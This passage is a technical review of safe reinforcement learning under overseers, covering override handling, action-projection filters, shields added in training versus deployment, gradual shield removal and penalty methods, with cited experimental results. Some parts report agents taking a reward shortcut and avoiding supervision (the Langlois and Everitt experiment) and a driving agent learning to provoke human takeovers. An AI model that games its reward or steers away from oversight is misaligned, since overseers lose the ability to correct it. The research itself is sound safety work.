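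The designer can have Q-learning treat the whisky and the off switch differently by choosing which action to record. If the designer records the proposed action after the agent drinks the whisky, the random movements become part of the world's dynamics, and Q-learning can learn to avoid the bottle. Q-learning continues to ignore the off switch if the designer keeps recording the executed action when the supervisor intervenes. The designer must know in advance which changes the agent should anticipate and which it should ignore. The method also works only when a replacement depends on what the policy does in the current state, not on what it would do in other states.

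### Values for states the agent won't reach

Ignoring overrides leads to a different problem from the covariate shift in the earlier sections, where the agent had no training data from post-override states. A Q-learning agent that trains under its overseer may have plenty of such data, and its Q-values can be correct for what it would earn from those states if nobody overrode it again. But those values are calculated as if the agent's own choices determined which states come next. While the overseer is on, the executed policy determines them, so the values are for a distribution of states that the agent won't encounter.

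In the two-state example, Q-learning estimates a return of 2 points but receives at most 1.75. The warehouse robot would value each trip outside as though it always came back with a box. More training under the same overseer doesn't correct these values, because the algorithm is supposed to converge to them.

In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent could do a task for real or in simulation, and in both versions a shortcut earned one point more than doing the task properly. A supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy took the shortcut there, which lost the agent 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real task and take the shortcut. They averaged close to −3 per episode, although doing the task properly in both versions would have earned nearly 2. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the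 simulation, where nobody intervened, and earned about 1.

Langlois and Everitt still consider the two lowest-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Whether ignoring overrides is a fault therefore depends on what the developer wants from training. Ignoring them lowers the agent's reward while the overseer is on, but keeps the agent from steering towards places where nobody is watching.

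Larger problems, where a neural network replaces the table, have a further complication. If the overseer always blocks an action, the network has no data on its effects and has to guess its value. Q-learning's target takes the highest value in the next state, so a guess that is too high can spread to the values of earlier states. When a mask removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, Krasowski and colleagues limit the maximum to the actions the mask allows:

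r + γ max_(a′ allowed) Q(s′,a′)

If the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken only over the actions the overseer allows, the learned values describe the best the agent can do within those limits. The target also no longer depends on untested estimates of the value of blocked actions.

### When many proposals lead to the same action

Projection is a common filter for steering angles, motor forces and other continuous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training under such a filter. Both use a policy, called the actor, and a critic that evaluates it. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of proposed actions and has to infer the filter's effect from data. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, so the critic learns the value of executed actions,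 and each update to the actor calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the filter's output.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), training under a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower final performance either. For some algorithms, such as A2C, even the updates are identical, because the policy samples its actions and the critic values only states, not actions. The updates differ when the policy is deterministic and the critic values individual actions.

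Both then suffer from action aliasing, in which the filter maps many proposed actions to one safe action. Suppose a filter limits a car to 10 metres per second. Proposals of 12, 20 and 30 all result in a speed of 10, with the same next state and reward. If the best speed is 8 and the value of driving at speed v is −(v − 8)², every proposal above 10 has a value of −4.

A deterministic policy improves by following the slope of the critic's values. With the filter in the environment, the update is the average of

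∇_θ π(s) · ∇_u Q(s,u)

where u is the proposed action. At a proposal of 20, a perfectly accurate critic is flat and the second factor is zero, so the car gets no signal to slow down. With the filter Φ in the policy, the update becomes

∇_θ π(s) · ∇_u Φ(s,u) · ∇_v Q(s,v), with v = Φ(s,u)

Now the critic's slope at 10 is −4, so it does indicate that slowing down would help. But changing the proposal from 20 to 19 doesn't change the filter's output, so the middle factor is zero and the policy still gets no signal. With several action dimensions, the policy can still learn to move along the edge of the safe set but gets no signal to move back across it. At a corner, where several limits meet, it loses the signal in more directions.

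The problem should be worse with the filter in the policy, because the filter's derivative across the edge is always zero. A learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can leave some slope to follow. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each. Putting the filter in the policy gave slightly better results on the pendulum but clearly worse ones on the other three, where several runs failed to converge.

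The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions:

w ‖u − Φ(s,u)‖²

For the car with w = 1, the penalty at a proposal of 20 is 100, and its slope pushes the proposal back towards 10. When the filter is part of the policy, developers can add the same distance directly to the policy's training loss. This moves unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe set, because the distance is zero once a proposal is safe. Markgraf and colleagues therefore proposed a second critic that estimates total future penalties. It can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set if that avoids later corrections.

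The table gives the mean return on each task, where numbers closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four values of w.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
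| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies helped on every task when the filter was in the policy. The distance loss did best in navigation, where an obstacle always blocks the direct path and the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks. With the filter in the environment, the penalty raised the mean return on only two of the four tasks, and a large penalty could lower it, as on the pendulum, where w = 2 reduced the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

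Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results biases the comparison in favour of the remedies, and returns varied widely between runs. Even so, the repaired versions with the filter in the policy were a real improvement over the unrepaired ones, which often failed outright. But they took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time as training with the filter in the environment, so that simpler design is still a reasonable place to start.

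Treating the filter as part of the environment is simpler, but the critic doesn't always have enough slope for this to work. When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026) used this design in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, 4 of 10 training runs stalled completely. The filter turned a range of proposals into the same action, and the critic had become flat over that range. Adding a penalty on the filter's corrections allowed training to resume.

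Runs also stalled when the critic was trained on executed actions, as the textbook recommends. One likely reason is that the actor still needs the critic's estimate for its proposed action. If the filter never lets a proposal of 20 through, a critic trained on executed actions has no data at 20, and its slope there is a guess. Such a critic does credit outcomes to the actions that caused them, as the textbook says, but the actor's update then has to pass through the filter as well, where the derivative across the edge is zero.

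## Should overrides begin in training or only at deployment?

The learners in the previous section trained with an overseer. A developer can also train the agent alone and add the overseer afterwards.

### Four combinations

The overseer can be on or off during training, and on or off when the agent is in use.

| | Overseer off in use | Overseer on in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer off in training** | No mismatch | Mismatch: overrides are new to the agent |
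| **Overseer on in training** | Mismatch: the agent has lost the protection it trained with | No mismatch, if the overseer is the same |

An agent that trained alone and then works under an overseer can do badly for two reasons. Overrides may take it to states it hasn't learned about, or its plan may depend on actions the overseer won't allow, even if it has learned every state well. For example, suppose the overseer replaces every advance by the forklift from the previous section with a reverse. A forklift that trained alone keeps proposing to advance, expecting 10 points, but gets only 2 each time. One that trained under the overseer can learn to wait and get 7. More data from the same states wouldn't help the first forklift, because it has already learned what each action does.

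Finding out when overrides should begin requires comparing two agents that both work under the overseer at deployment, only one of which trained with it. Comparing a single agent's results with the overseer on and off does not isolate the effect of training with it, because the overseer also prevents failures directly.

### Snake with and without a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested all four combinations on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through the corridors of a map and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield uses a model of the game to calculate each corridor's risk of a collision in the next few steps, and blocks the corridors that are too risky. It always leaves at least one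 corridor open, and the agent chooses among those that remain.

The main test used a deep Q-learning agent, a neural network that sees the whole map. Its rewards encouraged risk-taking: 10 points for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of it for 270,000 steps. The first had no shield, and the second had a strict shield with a risk threshold of 1%. The third also had the strict shield, and the fourth had a permissive one with a threshold of 50%. These last two lost 100 points for every action their shield blocked, whether or not they would have chosen it. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

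| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield with penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, how the agent had trained made no measurable difference. At a win rate of about 91%, the standard error of the difference between two agents over 1,000 games each is about 13 wins. The agent trained alone and the one trained under the strict shield differed by 7 wins, and even the largest gap in that column, 19, could be chance. The agent with the most wins had trained under a more permissive shield than the one it was tested with, so matching the two shields exactly doesn't seem to have mattered either.

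With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained under the strict shield, a difference far too large to be chance. In this game, removing a shield after training did much more harm than adding one.

Adding the shield to the agent trained without it raised its wins from 870 to 913, even though the agent had never experienced overrides in training. The shield eliminated losses from collisions, so the agent lost only when its opponent finished its apples first. That benefit could mask a small drop in performance from unfamiliar states, but if the drop were large, the agents trained under a shield should have done clearly better.

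Penalizing blocked actions recovered less than half of the wins that the shielded agents lost when the shield was off. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty applies to an action that might lead to a crash some steps later, rather than to the crash itself. This makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. This comparison can be misleading, as their results with the shield off show, because part of a shielded agent's training reward is due to the shield. A second deep agent, which had more reason to eat apples than to attack, showed the same pattern. It did better during training with a shield, but had fewer collisions in unshielded tests if it had trained without one.

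### Why a simpler agent gave a different result

Könighofer and colleagues also tested a much simpler Q-learning agent whose only information was the distance to the next apple. When tested with the shield on, this agent won 96 of 100 games if it had trained with the shield and 54 if it had trained without it. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the games played, and it is in the opposite direction to the deep agent's results. The explanations that follow are inferences.

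The simple agent couldn't represent danger because it had no information about where either snake was. It could only treat a crash as evidence about the distance to an apple. Suppose that heading for an apple earns 10 points nine times in ten and loses 100 points in a crash the tenth time. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so an agent trained without a shield may learn to avoid apples. With a shield to prevent the crash, the same move is worth up to 10 points. The deep agent could see the map, so it could learn to avoid crashes and still go for apples.

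If this is right, the 54 wins are weak evidence that overrides led the agent into unfamiliar states, because an agent that has information about only one distance can't be well prepared for some positions on the map and badly prepared for others. Instead, the agent had learned the wrong thing about apples from its training alone, and the shield couldn't correct that.

The shielded version probably also had more experience. Könighofer and colleagues measured the simple agent's training in games, and shielded games tend to last longer because the snake doesn't crash. They measured the deep agents' training in steps to avoid favouring the shielded ones. The two experiments also used different maps and rewards, so the agent's limited view may not explain the whole difference.

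### A shield added after training

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares a shield present from the start of training (pre-shielding) with one added after training (post-shielding). *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) instead uses these terms for masking and replacement, regardless of when the shield is added.

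The comparison covered five simulated problems: crossing a finishing line in time, keeping a ball bouncing, following a car, controlling a voltage converter and running an oil pump. To build each shield, Brorholt and colleagues divided the possible states into small cells and simulated every action from several points in each cell. They then found the cells from which the system could always stay safe. The shield allows any action that keeps the system inside those cells. This method relies on samples, so it doesn't prove the shield is safe, but tests with sufficiently fine sampling found no unsafe runs.

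An agent that trains without a shield may never learn that a crash matters. Brorholt and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for breaking a safety limit during training. They trained each agent ten times and tested it on 1,000 runs each time, leaving the penalty out of the measured cost. Overall, agents trained under the shield had lower costs than agents that received it later. Agents that never had a shield could achieve the lowest costs when the penalty was small, but they broke the safety limits. Larger penalties made these violations less common but did not eliminate them.

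For the car-following problem, they also tested whether a better choice of replacement action could make up for adding the shield late. The shield often allows several safe actions, so they tried four ways of choosing one for an agent trained without the shield and with a penalty of 10.

| Agent | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
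| Shield added later, chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Shield present from the start | 6,912 | not applicable |

The best of these rules reduced the loss by 5%, while training under the shield reduced it by 39%. Most of the loss therefore came from what the agent had learned to do rather than a poor choice of replacement action. The rule with the fewest interventions had the highest loss, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of the loss they cause.

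Brorholt and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between the shield and the strategy the agent learned without it. The car has to follow the one in front as closely as possible without hitting it. An agent trained without the shield may learn to follow too closely and brake later than the shield allows. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields added at deployment step in only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and that they can force it into safe but inefficient behaviour. An agent trained under the shield can learn to keep a distance at which it rarely has to brake hard. The gap would then come from a poor strategy rather than from unfamiliar states, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

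The deep Snake agent didn't have this problem, possibly because its task conflicted less with its shield. The best way to follow a car is to stay right at the shield's limit, whereas a snake that can't take one corridor can usually take another. That second corridor leads to an ordinary position that an agent trained without the shield has probably seen. The difference is unlikely to come from the Snake shield letting the agent choose its preferred safe action, since the same rule didn't help in the car-following problem.

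A shield added only at deployment can still be useful. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a shield to policies that manage diabetes. For one policy, the share of time that patients with type 2 diabetes spent in the target glucose range rose from 82.33% to 95.22%. The gain depended on a competent underlying policy, because the shield only corrects the policy's proposed actions and doesn't plan. The result supports using a shield, but it doesn't show whether to add one during training or only at deployment.

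### Chattering

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig studied chattering, another drawback of adding a filter only at deployment. The controller repeatedly proposes actions that would break a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them, so the system moves jerkily and inefficiently. Suppose a drone's policy proposes flying past a boundary. The filter turns the drone back, but a moment later the drone is again just inside the boundary. Because the policy responds only to the current state, it proposes much the same action, and the filter blocks it again.

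This can happen even in a state that was common in the policy's training, because the policy lacks information about the filter. It also makes overrides cluster, since each one returns the drone to a state where another is likely. The average override rate can therefore be low even if there are long stretches in which the filter intervenes at almost every step.

The main experiment used a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps it earned a reward of exp(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from its target position, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so perfect tracking would break them. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that left a safe way to continue.

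Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained some policies without the filter, subtracting a penalty β from the reward for each step outside the limits. They trained others with a filter that corrected every unsafe action, penalized the squared size of each correction with weight α, and started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. They trained five times in each setting and tested the resulting policies from 100 starting points. In the table, "jerkiness" measures how much the motor commands changed from step to step with the filter on.

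| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Alone, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Alone, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

With the filter on at deployment, the best policy trained with the filter had a return 7% higher than the policy trained without the filter or a penalty. Its lead over the best policy trained without the filter was 2%, or about 4 points, which is less than the reported variation of about 14 points within each setting. A penalty also reduced chattering without a filter in training. A penalty of 0.1 cut jerkiness from 16.4 to 4.7, compared with 7.5 for the filter-trained policy with the highest return. With a larger correction penalty,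 filtered training reached a jerkiness of 3.8 and a return of 210.7, both slightly better than the best policy trained without the filter.

A policy that trains alone can avoid much of the harm from adding a filter only at deployment if its reward teaches it where the limits are. Filtered training had a much clearer advantage in safety during training, with 0.22% of steps outside the limits, compared with at least 67% without the filter. Filtered training with all three changes also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than training alone without a penalty, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

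The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of starting overrides early, because all three changes were made together in these comparisons. In separate tests, starting from safe states improved both learning and the final return. The filter also differed slightly between training and evaluation. In training it was set to stay close to the policy's next action, and in evaluation to its next two, because this reduced chattering for every policy.

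When the filter was off, the filtered policy with α = 1 earned only 31.2. The policy with α = 10 kept its average return, but its results varied widely. Every policy in the study broke the limits without the filter. The policies trained alone earned more with the filter off, partly because they could then follow the path outside the limits, which the return didn't penalise. The drop from 222.1 to 200.2 therefore overstates how much unfamiliar overrides reduced the return.

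Tests on a real Crazyflie gave similar results. The drone had to fly a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum return of 375, and each controller made five flights with the filter on. The policy trained without the filter or a penalty earned 263.5, the one trained without the filter but with a penalty (β = 1) earned 311.7, and the one trained with the filter (α = 1) earned 316.1. Training with the filter was 20% better than training without the filter or a penalty, but only 1.4% better than training with the penalty alone. The penalty-only policy also flew more smoothly, scoring 143.8 on the jerkiness measure compared with 199.9 for the filtered policy.

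The 20% gain was larger than the gain in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest this was because the filter had a less accurate model of the real drone, so it had to be more cautious. A more cautious filter intervenes more, which makes flights with the filter less like the flights the unfiltered policy trained on.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that training under a filter doesn't have to limit how good an agent can become, even though the agent never gets to try some actions.

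They define a perfect filter in two steps. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which it is possible to avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state s if the next state is certain to be in Ω*. If φ(s,a) is the action executed when the agent proposes a, the filter is perfect if

φ(s,a) is safe for every proposal a, and φ(s,a) = a whenever a is already safe

The filter therefore prevents every failure and never changes a safe action. For an agent training under it, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

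V(s) = max_a [ r(s,φ(s,a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state after the executed action. The agent can propose anything, but the executed action is always safe, and every safe action is available by proposing it. Taking the maximum over all proposals is therefore the same as taking it over safe actions only:

V(s) = max_(a safe) [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ]

This is the equation for the best policy that never fails. It has only one solution, so the two best values are equal. Suppose that advancing is unsafe for the forklift and the filter turns it into a reverse. With the filter, the forklift's three proposals are worth 2, 7 and 2 points, so it learns to wait, which is also the best safe action.

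The result also covers nearly optimal agents. If a policy's value is within ε of the best value in the filtered world, then with the same filter in use, its value is within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

The proof requires every training episode to start in Ω*, rewards to be bounded, and the world, the rewards and the filter to stay the same over time. The learning algorithm must also converge in the filtered world, which usually requires it to keep trying enough different actions there. It must treat the filter as part of the world, so that the outcome of an override is attributed to the proposed action.

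The theorem compares agents with the best policy that never fails, so an agent that accepts an occasional failure may still earn more reward. It also covers only agents that have the filter both in training and in use. An agent trained without the filter, like the forklift that keeps proposing to advance, doesn't have this guarantee when one is added. It may do equally well, though, if it has learned to propose only safe actions.

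Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the result to two-player games, where an opponent might exploit a robot's restrictions. Suppose both players have perfect filters. If neither can do better by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to act unsafely. In a simulated game between four-legged robots, their method won more often than eight other safe-learning methods. They stress that the same filter must be present during both training and deployment.

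### Imperfect filters and limited training

Real filters are rarely perfect. If a filter blocks some safe actions, the agent can only become as good as the remaining actions allow. A forklift whose filter also turned waiting into reversing would earn 2 points however long it trained. Könighofer and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Snake, where the strict shield sometimes stopped the agent from eating an apple because of a slight risk, giving the opponent time to win. If a filter is too permissive, the agent can still fail.

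A learned filter may make both kinds of mistake. *FAITH* acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the deployed controller. The filter also changes while the policy trains, whereas the theorem by Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed one.

The theorem applies only in the limit of unlimited training and gives no convergence rate. After a fixed number of steps, an agent trained under a perfect filter could still be worse than one trained without a filter.

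Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the walls. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. The second filter used a learned estimate of safety, and the car had some violations, but fewer than when it trained without a filter.

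With either filter, the car's final return was at least as high as with no filter. On the circle task, the first filter led to clearly higher returns than the second filter or no filter, perhaps because an unfiltered car wasted many attempts driving into walls. These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance. But they compare agents that always had a filter with agents that never did, so they don't show what happens when a filter is added later.

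### Safety in training or experience of danger

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a trade-off. Adding a filter only at deployment is simple, but the policy may never learn to be safe by itself. Using a filter during training makes exploration safer, but the policy may come to rely on it.

If an agent learns in the physical world, safety during training may be reason enough to begin overrides then. In the main simulation by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone policies trained without overrides spent at least two-thirds of their training steps outside the limits. A real drone could crash if it did that.

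In simulation, the argument for training without overrides is that the agent experiences danger and its consequences. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a complex robot, such as a humanoid, fails to discover new or efficient behaviour. The Snake agents trained under a shield had never experienced the crashes it could predict, and they crashed more once it was removed.

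However, experiencing danger doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to avoid it. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid patrolled by another character. The agent with a shield quickly learned to reach the goal, but the agent without one never learned to avoid the character effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training. In a second grid, with slippery tiles next to lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

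The value of this experience also depends on how often the overseer will be missing. The Snake results allow a rough calculation. Let x be the share of games in which the shield fails completely. Per 1,000 games, the agent trained alone can expect 913 − 43x wins, and the agent trained under a permissive shield with a penalty can expect 925 − 184x. These are equal when

x = 12/141, or about 8.5%

If the shield fails less often than that, the agent trained under it wins at most 12 more games, a difference that could be due to chance. If the shield fails in every game, the agent trained without it wins 129 more. Experiencing danger in training therefore helps protect an agent against the loss of its overseer, and in this game it reduced performance under the shield very little. The reduction would be large in the car-following problem, where training without the shield raised the cost of working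 under it by well over half.

The calculation assumes that the shield is present or absent for a whole game. An overseer that misses a single dangerous action leaves the agent unprotected for only a few steps, although one step can be enough for a collision.

A developer who has already trained an agent alone can also continue its training for a while with the overseer on. The closest evidence comes from a paper on language models, *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that presents its task and tools and returns the results. Like an overseer, a harness changes what the agent encounters, and developers can add it before or after training. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning had success rates 20.7 to 22.5 points higher when it trained with a more informative harness than when the same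 harness was added afterwards.

A short period of further training with the new harness closed part of the gap between adding it after training and having it from the start. In one comparison, success was 69.3% when the harness was added after training, 71.5% after the further training and 83.2% when it was present from the start. With an even more informative harness, the figures were 67.6%, 75.9% and 82.1%. The further training therefore closed about a sixth of the gap in the first case and more than half in the second. Results could differ for an overseer that blocks actions, because it removes options rather than adding information as these harnesses do.

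## Can an agent trained under an overseer do without one?

Some overseers are available only during training. A simulator can run a filter that is too slow for a robot's onboard computer, and a person can watch one robot in a laboratory but not a thousand in use. After training, the agent has to act safely without the overseer.

An agent trained under an overseer never sees the consequences of the actions the overseer blocks. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase proposes a step over the edge, and the overseer replaces it with a step back. If the training data pairs the proposed step with the outcome of the step back, the robot learns that proposing to step over the edge is harmless. If the data records the executed step instead, the robot has no data on stepping over the edge. In both cases, the robot may fall the first time it acts without the overseer, and it has no practice regaining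 its balance on a stair.

Masking can leave a similar gap, because a neural network can only extrapolate the value of actions that were always blocked. Once the mask is removed, the agent may well choose one of those actions. This probably explains why the Snake agents that Könighofer and colleagues trained under a shield did worse without it.

### Removing the shield gradually

A developer can supply some of the missing experience by removing the overseer in stages. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared sudden and gradual removal in six small grid worlds. The tasks included crossing a maze of traps, getting past patrolling robots and travelling on limited fuel. The agent never sees the full state, so a program tracks every state it could be in. The overseer, called a shield, allows an action only if the agent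 can still reach its goal afterwards without any risk of entering a forbidden state.

Carr and colleagues tested five learning algorithms and reported violation counts for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that learns from whole episodes. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In the removal tests, they kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0, while the agent continued to learn. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds, counting at most one per episode.

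| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agent had about a hundredth as many violations after training when the overseer was removed gradually rather than suddenly. The amount of experience with failure can't explain this difference, because after sudden removal the agent failed in almost half of the 4,000 remaining episodes and so had far more examples of what the blocked actions do.

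A more likely explanation is that gradual removal provides more useful examples. Suppose an episode has ten dangerous moments, and at each one the agent proposes a fatal action half the time. Without a shield, it has a 0.2% chance of reaching the tenth moment, so it learns almost nothing about the later dangers. If the shield applies with probability 0.95 at each moment, a fatal action gets through 2.5% of the time, and the agent reaches the tenth moment in 80% of episodes. Across episodes, it sees the consequences of unsafe actions at every stage of the task, and most episodes still provide examples of success.

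The agent that never had a shield did worst, the reverse of the result in Snake. Rewards are rare in these worlds, and an untrained agent without a shield seldom finds them. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield but reaches the exit after about 47 with one. The shield therefore helped the agent learn the task itself. The agents in the removal tests also kept training after the shield was gone, whereas the Snake agents were tested immediately.

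Removing the shield gradually still involves some real failures. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not a safety problem. A developer could also use it in a simulator, but not on a machine where any of those 27 violations might injure someone.

### Making overrides costly

Penalizing each override lets an agent learn which proposals to avoid without having to fail, and can also remove an incentive to seek help. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) warns that an agent may learn to drive towards the edge of the road because this makes a human take over. If a car earns 7 points on a bend by itself and 10 when a skilled driver takes over, the penalty must exceed 3 points to make provoking a takeover worse than driving alone. The paper's method penalizes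 the agent only at the first step of a takeover, by an amount that depends on how far its action differed in direction from the human's.

The CBF-RL method of Yang and colleagues combines a penalty with a filter during training, then removes both. The designer writes a function h(q) that is positive when position q is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed velocity v that satisfies

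∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes. With α = 2 per second, a robot one metre from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2. Apart from a scaling factor, the filter's contribution to the reward is

min(∇h(q) · v + α h(q), 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

where v_safe is the velocity after filtering and σ sets the scale for corrections. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the limit, and the rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows. A safe proposal costs nothing.

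Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

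The agent trained with only the filter performed almost perfectly with the filter in place, but without it did worse than an agent that had never had any protection. Training with the penalty removed most of this dependence, whether or not the filter was also used. Agents trained with the penalty alone scored 91.9%, compared with 92.7% for those trained with both, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was larger when random disturbances were added to the agent's movement, at 87.6% and 91.7%. The filter's clearer benefits came during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

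Even the agent trained with both parts failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it. The agent is fairly reliable when deployed without the filter, but less safe than with it.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real machine with no filter. The robot walked around obstacles when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter and penalty could not climb. These were demonstrations without measured success rates. The method requires a hand-written safety function for each task, so it suits hazards that a designer can describe as a distance.

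The filter's mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to the agent. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid in a similar way and also removes the filter and the extra reward afterwards, acknowledges this. Wu and colleagues, who keep the same filter, avoid this problem and need no penalty for overrides.

### Ending the episode with a penalty

Under other conditions, a guarantee is possible for an agent acting without its overseer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced SAILR, a method in which an override ends the training episode.

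SAILR needs a backup policy μ that is reasonably safe from the starting state. Let F(s,a) be the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures counting for less. F(s,μ) is the same estimate when the backup policy also chooses the current action. The overseer intervenes if

F(s,a) − F(s,μ) > η

where η is a small threshold. The rule compares the agent's action with the backup's instead of setting a fixed limit on risk. In a state where the backup would probably fail too, the agent remains free to try something else.

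When the overseer intervenes, the backup policy takes control of the real system, but the agent's training record ends with the action it proposed, which gets a reward of −1. All other steps keep their normal rewards, between 0 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these shortened episodes.

Suppose the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible value in this modified task, and F is a suitably cautious estimate that doesn't understate the risk. Wagener and colleagues proved that, with no overseer,

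failure probability ≤ F₀ + η/(1 − γ) + ε

where F₀ is the estimated failure probability of the backup policy from the start, and γ is the discount factor. With F₀ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and η = 0, the limit is 3%. With γ = 0.99, raising η to just 0.001 increases it to 13%, because small extra risks can add up over many steps.

Acting safely can reduce reward, but the agent earns at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε less than any other policy, where P is the probability that the other policy would trigger an override. If the maximum reward is 100 and the best policy would trigger an override in 1% of runs, the agent loses at most about 2 points.

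The safety proof divides the agent's unsupervised runs by whether the agent ever proposes an action that the overseer would have flagged. If it never does, the run goes exactly as it would have with the overseer present, so the overseer's own safety limit applies. The proof counts every other run as a failure. In training, the agent would have lost a point on each of those runs, and a policy within ε of the best can lose that point with probability at most ε.

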